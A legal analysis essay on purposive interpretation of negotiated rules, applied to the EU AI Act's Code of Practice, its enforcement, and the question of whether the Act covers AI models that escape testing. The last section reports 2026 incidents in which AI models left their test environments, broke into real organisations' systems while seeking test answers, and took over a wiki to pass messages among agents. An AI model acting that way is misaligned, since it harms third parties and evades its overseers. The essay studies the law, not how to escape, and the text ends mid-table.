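When the Court of Justice of the EU interprets a provision, it routinely considers the objectives of the rules the provision belongs to, along with its wording and context. One practical reason, which the Court gave in *CILFIT* (1982), is that EU laws exist in several equally authentic languages, so interpreting them involves comparing the versions. The EU now has 24 official languages, and a word that an English-speaking negotiator fought for may have no exact equivalent in the others. However, the Court accepts that purpose cannot override clear and precise wording.

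The EU Court of Justice's rulings on air passengers show how far this method can go. A 2004 EU regulation gives passengers €250 to €600 when an airline cancels their flight, but for delays it expressly provides only lesser remedies, such as meals and refunds. In *Sturgeon* (2009), the Court extended the compensation to delays of three hours or more. It reasoned that these passengers lose as much time as those on cancelled flights, that the legislators wanted a high level of protection, and that legislators must also respect equal treatment. Airlines argued that the ruling contradicted the text, but the Court confirmed it in 2012. Although the Commission proposed longer thresholds in 2013, national governments did not agree on a common position until June 2025. Meanwhile, airlines had to follow the Court's reading.

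Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, including agreement established by their later practice. Article 32 lets them use the negotiating record to confirm the result, but they may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

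The Convention combines textual and purposive elements in a single rule and does not specify which should prevail when they conflict. But if the parties' later practice shows that they have settled on a meaning, an interpreter has to take that into account, a safeguard that a court reading a statute does not have to provide.

Another reply is that later interpretations change the balance of a deal but cheat no one, because the parties know who will interpret the text and how. EU legislators write for a court that considers purpose, California's legislators told courts to read SB 53 liberally, and companies that signed the Code's safety chapter accepted a recital in favour of purposive interpretation. Anyone who agrees to a vague word accepts some risk that it will be interpreted against them. The reply is persuasive if that risk was small enough, or foreseeable enough, that the party would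 have agreed anyway.

### What a party would have refused

A simple trade with illustrative numbers makes the condition precise. Companies want a research exemption, civil society groups want mandatory audits, and each side's outcome without a deal is set at zero. Companies gain 4 from the exemption and lose 3 from the audits. Civil society groups gain 4 from the audits and lose 3 from the exemption. Both sides come out 1 ahead, so they accept the deal.

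| Outcome (illustrative values) | Companies | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|
| Text as agreed | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Interpreter narrows the exemption | 1 − 3 = −2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Interpreter reads the audits down | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

If a regulator reads the exemption so narrowly that it is worth only 1 to companies, they still lose 3 from the audits. Their gain of 1 becomes a loss of 2, and they would have refused the deal. A lenient reading can undo the compromise just as thoroughly. If a regulator accepts a light internal review as an "audit", civil society groups get 1 instead of 4 and still have to accept the exemption, so they would have refused too. Neither regulator changed the text, and each could cite a respectable purpose, safety for the first and innovation for the second.

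The conclusion depends on what the companies expected to happen if they refused the deal. If they had expected a harsher law, which they valued at −4, they would have preferred the deal even with the narrowed exemption, which they valued at −2. A company that now says it would never have agreed has to explain what it thinks would have happened instead.

It also depends on the risk that the parties saw. Let p be the chance, as companies judged it when they agreed, that an interpreter would narrow the exemption. Their expected gain from the deal was then 1 − 3p, which is positive when p is below one third. A company that put the chance at one in five expected 0.4 and would have accepted, so if an interpreter then narrows the exemption, the company has lost a gamble it chose to take. At one in two, it expected −0.5 and would have refused. If companies also saw a chance q that the audits would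 turn out lighter than agreed, their expected gain was 1 − 3p + 2q. A party can more easily accept an interpreter who errs in both directions than one whose errors always favour the other side.

### Why a reading can outlast the agreement

The losing party can ask the legislature to restore the deal, but whether it succeeds depends on who can block a change. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that strictness runs from 0 to 10 and that two bodies must both consent to any change in the law. One prefers a strictness of 3 and the other prefers 7, and each likes an outcome less the further it is from its own preference. They compromised on 5.

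Suppose two bodies must both agree to change a law. On a policy scale, one prefers 3 and the other 7, and they compromise at 5. If a regulator reads the law as if it stood at 6.5, the body at 3 wants to return to 5, but the body at 7 refuses because 6.5 is closer to what it wanted. A reading at 3.5 would also survive, because the body at 3 would block a return to 5. The two bodies won't agree to overturn any reading between 3 and 7, since any move that helps one hurts the other.

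Even a more extreme reading does not restore the compromise. If the regulator reads the law at 8, both bodies want a less strict rule, but the body at 7 will accept nothing below 6, because 6 is as far from its preference as 8 is. They will agree on something between 6 and 7. A regulator who knew these positions and wanted the strictest lasting result would choose 7 from the start.

In the EU, Parliament and the Council must both agree to amend the AI Act, with the further obstacle that in general only the Commission can propose the amendment. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which could therefore protect its own reading by proposing nothing. But the model leaves out some ways to get past a block. Negotiators can offer a concession on another subject in return for repealing a reading, and elections can change the institutions' preferences.

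In *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, Christiansen and Eskridge (2014) studied 275 Supreme Court decisions that Congress overrode in those years. They counted a statute as an override if it overruled the decision, would have changed its result, or changed its consequences for later cases. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998.

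Most of these statutes were routine, bipartisan updates, sometimes passed decades after the decision. A smaller group, which Christiansen and Eskridge call "restorative", came from legislators who thought the Court had gone back on an earlier commitment. The leading example is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which overrode as many as twelve decisions that had weakened protections against workplace discrimination. The total of 275 is therefore far higher than the number of bargains Congress restored. Even a restorative override shows only what later legislators thought the original deal had been.

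Christiansen and Eskridge found that Congress was more likely to override a decision that relied on the plain meaning of the text, especially when the justices had inferred that meaning from other parts of the law or adopted it despite strong legislative history to the contrary. Overrides were also more likely when the Court had rejected a federal agency's interpretation. Christiansen and Eskridge do not claim that either factor caused the overrides, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the textualist idea that keeping to the words reliably preserves what legislators wanted.

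The study cannot show how many of the surviving decisions Congress accepted and how many it disliked but could not agree to reverse. The election law scholar Richard Hasen, who found an even steeper decline in overrides, links it to party polarisation. According to SCOTUSblog, Christiansen and Eskridge agree about the likely cause but expected the downturn to be temporary. Even when Congress does override a decision, courts often keep relying on it, as *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* documents.

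### When a party stops supporting the interpreter

A party that cannot reverse an interpretation may turn against the institution that produced it. The United States did so at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel first decides a trade dispute and either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body. WTO members instructed both bodies to apply the customary rules of treaty interpretation and not to add to or diminish the rights and obligations in the agreements. In practice, the customary rules are those of the Vienna Convention.

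The longest dispute was over "zeroing", a US method of calculating anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a company sells abroad for less than at home. If a company sold one item for $20 below the home price and another for $20 above it, there would be no dumping on average. US officials would count the second difference as zero instead of letting it offset the first, so they would find dumping.

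The trade agreement did not mention zeroing, but it included a clause, which US negotiators had pressed for, telling panels to accept a national authority's interpretation where the text permits more than one. In a series of rulings starting in 2004, the Appellate Body applied the Vienna rules and concluded that the agreement did not permit zeroing, so the clause had no effect in those cases. In the American account, the United States had accepted binding rulings in return for some deference, which it did not receive.

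In its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the body of failing to follow the text and of adding to US obligations. A witness told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that Robert Lighthizer, who headed the office, had complained that WTO members tried to "gain concessions through lawsuits that they could never get at the negotiating table". There were also procedural complaints that the body's members heard cases after their terms had ended, missed the 90-day limit for rulings and treated earlier rulings as binding precedents, according to Do (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business.

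Defenders of the Appellate Body blame the agreements more than the judges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, they argue that the texts are vague, that treaty interpretation is inherently flexible, and that the body lacked resources. In *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a critic called the accusation of chronic rule-breaking false and said that the United States had lost far more WTO cases than any other member.

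The United States could stop the Appellate Body from hearing appeals without winning this argument, because the WTO appoints the body's members by consensus and one country can prevent appointments. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection process for the hundredth time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no members, which leaves the ruling unresolved. According to Do, the United States did this after a panel ruled for China in September 2020, and kept its tariffs on Chinese goods.

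Other members have preserved part of the system. By March 2026, 61 of them had joined an interim arrangement for appeals, which had resolved two cases (EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). They also continue to bring disputes, with 55 new cases by October (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). On 24 November, Brazil requested a panel on US duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

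The episode shows that a powerful party can disable an interpreter it distrusts, even when this harms members who were content with the rulings. It does not show that the rulings were wrong, or that stricter attention to the text would have kept American support. A government that wanted more freedom to impose tariffs had reason to dislike any effective court of appeal. The power to block appointments is also unusual. AI companies have no such power over the Court of Justice, though any of them can refuse to sign the next code of practice.

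### A test for any case

Four questions help to decide whether a reading has undone a compromise:

1. **Which concession did the parties trade?** Drafts, amendments and statements from the time are better evidence than later recollections. If nobody negotiated the point, the interpreter is filling a gap and there is no trade to undo.
2. **Who loses that concession under the new reading?** The loss matters most when that party still has to pay its side of the bargain in full.
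3. **Would that party have refused?** The answer depends on its realistic alternative and on how likely the reading seemed when it agreed. Companies and campaigners usually have no vote, so their refusal counts only if it would have moved someone who did.
4. **Can anyone correct the decision?** A higher court may reverse it, or the legislature may amend the text, unless someone who prefers the new reading can block the change.

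If a court read SB 53 as requiring outside audits, large developers would fairly clearly lose a concession they had won, the removal of the audit duty. It is less certain that the bill needed this concession to become law, because Governor Newsom might have signed a version with the duty, which his own working group had inspired. California's Supreme Court could overturn the reading. If it did not, the developers would need a new bill and the governor's signature.

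## How the EU interprets and enforces its Code of Practice

Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a provider "may rely on" a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. Signing the EU's Code of Practice does not, though people often say it does. Article 55 has the same rule for models with systemic risk.

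A presumption of conformity would put the burden of proof on the Commission, but a provider that has followed the Code can only offer this as evidence of compliance. The Commission decides how much weight to give that evidence. Signing the Code proves very little by itself, because the evidence is what the company did.

For a diligent company, the gap between following the Code and complying with the Act is probably small. The Commission found the Code adequate in August 2025, so it would struggle to argue that a provider that had carried out every measure had still broken the Act. EU courts protect people who relied on precise assurances from an authority, and a published finding of adequacy comes close to one. The protection is weaker where the Code is vague. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, mentions the criteria for reporting serious incidents as a question the Code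 leaves open. A company can sincerely believe it has complied on such a point while the Commission disagrees.

### A power the Commission no longer has

Until July 2026 the Commission could have gone further. The original Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, let it approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act did not define this phrase, but it probably meant that authorities throughout the EU would have to accept the code as a way of showing compliance. It is less likely to have meant that an approved code would bind every provider, including those that refused to sign. Article 53(4) gives providers that do not adhere to "an approved code of practice" another way to comply, which would make no sense if approval bound everyone.

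The Digital Omnibus removed this power. Under the Council of the EU's text, the Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the providers' duties and publishes the result, so an adequate code stays voluntary. Under the amended *Article 56*, the Commission can still impose common rules on all providers, but only if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

The same amendment reduced the member states' influence somewhat. Their representatives sit on the AI Board, which used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office. The Commission now decides, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so it judges both whether the Code is good enough and whether each company has followed it. Parliament and the Council voted for this change, which makes it a renegotiation of the rules rather than a departure from them.

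Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, apparently by oversight, although the procedure for approving one is gone. A very literal reader could conclude that no provider adheres to an approved code any more, so every signatory must prove its compliance by other means. That reading would make the Code nearly worthless, and it conflicts with the start of Article 53(4), which lets providers rely on codes without requiring approval. For a sister code on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission has taken the sensible view that a single adequacy assessment now has the same legal effects as the old procedure (European Commission, *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026).

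### Who interprets the Code

Signatories of the safety chapter have agreed to read it in light of its purpose and in accordance with any AI Office guidance. This gives the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI unusual weight. Guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Court of Justice has held in competition cases that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice without giving reasons. A company that has not signed the Code can therefore rely on a lenient passage in the guidelines and contest a strict one. A signatory that contests a strict passage has to explain why it agreed to follow such guidance.

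The guidelines are lenient on fine-tuning and strict on internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. But the duties can apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The rule on internal use draws on a recital of the Act, so the Commission can cite the legislators' own words for it.

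In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help the Code's signatories apply it coherently. There were 29 signatories at the time, according to the newsletter edition *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Treaty parties can settle what a treaty means by how they apply it, and the Taskforce gives the signatories and their regulator a similar opportunity. The civil society groups that bargained over the Code did not sign it, so they do not belong to the Taskforce as signatories. If the Taskforce agreed on how large an increase in capability still counts as "minor", the companies and the regulator would be setting a limit on the exemption from outside testing without the campaigners who had fought over that exemption.

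Those groups do have some access through the Advisory Forum, a separate stakeholder body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the Forum's 16 November meeting, the AI Office described its enforcement work and members elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, an arm of the group that had criticised the Code's treatment of discrimination.

The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise on classifying and evaluating models, according to the European Commission. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or at least 31 experts, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then use its powers but is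 not required to.

### A full signatory, xAI and Meta

xAI, the AI company linked to the social network X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Google signed all three chapters.

| | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | All that apply to its models | All that apply to its models |
| Proof on documentation and copyright | The Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
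| Proof on systemic risk | The Code | The Code | Other adequate means |
| Agreed to purposive reading of the safety chapter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | The same |

The companies differ mostly in how the Commission says it will treat them. When it published the Code, it promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other providers (AI, Data & Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Under the guidelines, signatories will also get more trust, while non-signatories can expect more information requests and will have to give more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). xAI presumably falls under both policies, depending on the chapter.

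Meta never accepted the Code's recital on purposive interpretation or its clause about AI Office guidance, so unlike signatories, it can argue from the Act alone. But the Commission needs a standard for judging "adequate means", and the Code is the obvious candidate. The Commission has already told non-signatories of the related code on AI-generated content that they may have to compare their own measures with that code's.

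Whether that is fair to Meta depends on what the parties conceded to each other. Codes of practice were in neither Parliament's nor the Council's original position. They entered the Act during closed negotiations in late 2023, apparently after France, Germany and Italy had opposed untested binding rules for foundation models and proposed self-regulation instead. If non-signatories had to match the code measure for measure, it would no longer be the voluntary instrument those governments had asked for. Requiring non-signatories to compare their measures with the code seems reasonable, because the Commission can then see where to look. Treating every difference as a breach would depart from the agreement, since the Act expressly allows "alternative" means.

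### From a request to a fine

Few outsiders can formally start the process. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and insiders can report anonymously. Someone outside both groups, such as a novelist who suspects that a provider left pirated books out of its training summary, has no formal channel.

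The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" but does not have to. Its request for information must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The provider "shall supply" what the Office asks for. The provider can answer through lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, whether or not earlier answers were sufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In September 2026 it was building its own secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission*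 (2026).

The next power is to request measures. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training summaries and EU representatives. The list oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can request safety measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", yet it can restrict or withdraw a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". Under a literal reading, the Commission could withdraw a model more easily than it could order the provider to finish a risk assessment.

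This may be a drafting error, and a purposive reading would treat the power to withdraw a model as including the power to order something milder. It may also be a concession, if legislators wanted the Commission to have evidence from its own testing before telling a company how to make a model safe. Either way, a breach of Article 55 can still lead to a fine, which limits the practical harm of the literal reading.

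During a dialogue with the Commission about measures, a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. He thinks it could produce results without years of litigation, which seems right. It can also replace part of the Code with a bargain between one company and the Commission. Article 93 gives rights groups and rival companies no say in such a settlement, although they had a say in the Code.

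The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets a single ceiling for fines, 3% or €15 million, which applies equally to ignored requests, misleading answers and refused access. Some sources give the wrong maximum. Christoph, for example, gives 1% or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but those figures come from a separate rule on AI systems, as Mondaq explains.

When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account any commitments the company made in a code of practice. The article does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that tried to keep its commitments will ask for a reduction. If a company signed the code and did nothing, its signature may help to prove that the breach was intentional or negligent, which the article requires for a fine.

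The provider can answer the preliminary findings. It also has the procedural rights of EU product safety law where the Act has no more specific ones, according to a recital that appears with Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. It can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which would interpret the Act itself and treat the Code as evidence of what compliance can look like. The Commission's finding that the Code is adequate would not bind them. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine on any model provider, so the courts had not heard such a case.

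### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more credible because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, and the article quotes the request's title. The later date falls on the weekend when, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests.

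That figure is probably the total for both sets of requests, although Mondaq gives it for the copyright set alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 others had received questions about copyright and training data. It also reports that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

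The document's title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient. The Digital Omnibus created a "simple request" for AI systems, which a company may decline to answer, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. The rule for models has no such option, so a model provider that relied on the title and did not reply would risk the full 3% fine.

Mondaq reports that the safety questions covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation, which was the most disputed subject in the drafting of the Code. Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. The guidance matters more to signatories than the questions do, because they have agreed to read the safety chapter in line with such guidance. It could fill a gap that the negotiators left by describing good testing methods, or undo part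 of what companies won in the final draft by narrowing the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

### Leniency as a form of interpretation

Article 53 requires providers to publish a training summary and keep a copyright policy, with no allowance for effort or good intentions. Supervision was softer in practice for the first year. Mätzler describes it as "very cooperative", and the Commission announced in 2025 that it would regard signatories of the Code that had not implemented everything at once as acting in good faith rather than as having broken the Act.

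Much of this leniency was part of the compromise, since Parliament and the Council had voted for a first year without fines. The timing is also a good excuse, since the Commission published the Code only 16 working days before the duties applied. That is shorter than the Code's suggested period for advertising for outside evaluators, which is 20 working days. Still, the good-faith promise went a little further than the law. It covered only signatories, and it treated partial compliance as acceptable, not just unpunished.

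Staff numbers affect some duties more than others. The unit that oversees the most advanced models had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not change the budget procedure, so it guarantees no money. It also gives the Office more work, including supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models.

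A small unit can easily tell when a company hasn't published its training summary. Judging whether the company assessed risks seriously, or made a real effort to hire outside evaluators, takes experts and access. Understaffing therefore weakens the safety duties more than the publication duties, although the Act gives no reason to rank them that way. Copyright holders are likely to get more of what they negotiated for than the groups that wanted independent testing.

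The AI Office was also lenient in choosing which companies received requests in August. Its copyright requests apparently skipped companies that had published no summary but were talking to the office. This is easy to defend as a use of scarce staff, because a company that answers informal questions doesn't need formal ones. But the Act requires a summary that the public can read, and private talks with the regulator don't give authors and publishers that information.

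A company probably could not later rely on this tolerance as a full defence in court, since EU law protects expectations based on clear assurances, not on an authority's silence. The tolerance could still help it contest a fine, which requires intent or negligence. A company that had described its practice to the AI Office for a year without objection would have a decent argument that it had acted with neither. The informal dialogues may also shape what competitors regard as normal, which matters because the Code often measures companies against the state of the art.

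The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that enforcement can start gently and become stricter later. The law's heaviest duties took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, imposed no fines in the first year, and fined X €120 million in December 2025. Christoph points out that the officials behind those cases had more staff and years of experience in competition law.

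Training summaries will give an early indication of how the AI Act will be enforced. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the August 2027 deadline for older models also applies to these summaries. Some companies without a summary may therefore still be within the law. If the AI Office continues to accept dialogue in place of publication after that date, companies will in practice be able to inform the regulator without informing the public.

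## Whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing

In 2026 several companies' models left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Lawyers, lawmakers and the Commission disagree about whether the companies had any duties under the EU AI Act at that point.

### The incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's production systems during an internal test of their hacking skills, looking for the test's answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) described that day as OpenAI's latest publicly available model. Another was a more capable prototype. OpenAI later added that the prototype was for internal research only and never intended for release, and that the company had deactivated it after the incident.

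Two other OpenAI cases date from the spring. In May, models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI reported this case to the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

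After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incidents were in April. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

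Whether the AI Act applies depends less on the damage than on whether each model was already on the EU market. OpenAI's prototype was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by 21 July, but the attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The Commission will therefore need to know whether the model was on the market on 9 July, and whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on the market on the date of each run.

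### The texts side by side

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out much of the relevant wording, with arguments on both sides. It is a legal memorandum written at Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

| Text | Content | Duties before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions | No |
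| Article 3(63), definition of a GPAI model | Leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market | No |
| Articles 3(9) and 3(10), placing on the market | The first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity | No |
| Recital 97 | A model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service; models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations | Yes, for some internal use |
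| Recitals 110 and 114 | Systemic risks can arise over a model's whole lifecycle; providers should evaluate models in particular before first placing them on the market | Yes |
| Article 55 | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", marketing or use, and report serious incidents without undue delay | Yes, if "development" includes work before release |
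| Commission guidelines | The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training; versions that the provider later builds from that run are the same model | Yes |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories assess risks over the whole lifecycle, including before release, and continue development only if the risks are acceptable; they report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen | Yes |

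The texts in the table do not have equal legal force. Pistillo cites a line of Court of Justice rulings that a recital cannot override an article, so the word "always" in Recital 97 cannot override Article 2(8) on its own. The guidelines bind only the Commission, and the Code counts only as evidence of compliance.

The exception for real-world testing is also of limited help to the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. That describes a trial a company plans, such as trying out a medical tool in a hospital, and OpenAI did not plan one on Hugging Face's servers.

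### The argument that the exemption covers the whole test

The exemption in Article 2(8) covers "any" testing before release and does not require the company to keep control of the model. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes a prototype that has never been on the market, so the prototype cannot be a GPAI model with systemic risk, and Article 55 does not apply to it. An escape does not place the model on the market, because that requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face.

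In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies, by definition, run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. Küsters suggests that the Commission could close the gap through the Code or new guidance. If the exemption is as wide as Küsters thinks, though, the Commission could use guidance only to invite voluntary reporting.

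Some people who negotiated the Act read the exemption broadly. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They were campaigning for AI liability rules that the EU had shelved, so a wide gap in the Act suited their argument. Benifei also told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, require mitigation and recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". The two statements are consistent if Benifei thinks these powers begin when a model is released.

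The Act is meant to get companies to look for dangerous abilities before they release a model. A practical argument against applying it to escapes is that some companies may search less hard if an accident during testing can lead to a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. However, a company can reduce that risk by containing its tests better, which is what the people an escape could harm would want.

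The argument works for the prototype, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market on 9 July, because the testing would then have come after its release. OpenAI could reply that it tested a special version with fewer refusals, which customers could not use. That distinction is weak, and the Commission's guidelines treat such versions as the same model.

### The argument that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU

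The Commission official whose view started this dispute would apply the Act only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. But in October, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express. The trigger is the same in both accounts, but they differ on when the duties begin.

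The best argument for the official's position starts from the word "activity". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity, and an attack on another company's servers is none of these, whatever the company intended. Pistillo points to a similar distinction in EU chemicals law, which relaxes some rules for scientific research only if the work takes place "under controlled conditions", with measures to limit people's exposure. Pistillo uses the comparison to interpret a different exemption, for models that serve only scientific research, but the reason for the distinction applies equally well here. Legislators can safely leave an experiment alone while it stays in the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" for agents that get out. A court that considers the Act's objectives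 as well as its wording would probably give this argument weight.

But the end of the exemption does not by itself create a duty. Article 55 binds providers of GPAI models, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. If a company never sold a prototype, the Commission needs to identify another event that counts as market placement. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, responded that this is "not enough for legal certainty".

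Pistillo explains how the Act could cover internal use. A provider puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, the model inside that system then counts as placed on the market. This reasoning could cover a model that a company's staff use for their daily work, particularly staff in Europe. It applies much less well to a test, since Article 2(8) exempts testing before the system goes into service, and Pistillo also places pre-deployment testing outside the Act. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI had used the prototype for something other than testing.

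If the duties begin only when a model escapes, as the official's reading implies, the company cannot already have broken a duty to assess the risk of escape. It would only have to report the incident and limit the harm. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which requires a duty that applied during that research. The official's reading therefore supports a case about late or missing reports better than the case the Commission is said to be preparing.

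The condition that an incident must affect the EU is easier to meet in some cases than in others. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris and many European users. Anthropic has not named the three organisations that its models attacked, and the Commission has asked both companies whether any victims are based in the EU.

### The argument that the duties apply throughout

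The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. On this view, the Act applied to OpenAI during the test because the company already had a model with systemic risk on the market.

The legislators evidently expected some duties to apply before a model's release. Article 55 mentions development alongside marketing and use. If the Act exempted all work before release, "development" would cover only later work on released models. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that will pass the computing threshold can also arise before training ends.

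The scope of this view depends on whether the duties apply to the company or to the model. If they apply to the company, releasing one model brings everything else in the company's laboratories under the Act. The text gives little support for this reading, because Article 55 regulates models, not companies. It would also be odd for a laboratory with one systemic-risk model on the market to lose the exemption entirely while a rival that had released nothing could run the same experiments freely.

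The better interpretation is that the duties apply to each model separately. The Act then applies to a model only once it is released, but from that point the provider must be able to show that it assessed the risks of developing it. This interpretation gives effect to both Article 2(8) and the word "development". It covers tests of GPT-5.6 Sol after its release, and it lets the Commission examine how a company tested a model that it later sold. It does not cover a prototype that the company never releases.

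The guidelines could still bring OpenAI's prototype under the Act. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market, the Commission can treat the two as one model. OpenAI could object that the guidelines do not bind it, but it signed the safety chapter, which weakens that objection.

The table applies the three arguments to the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. The last column uses the version in which the duties follow each model.

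| Model | Exemption covers the whole test | Act applies once the EU is affected | Duties follow the model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
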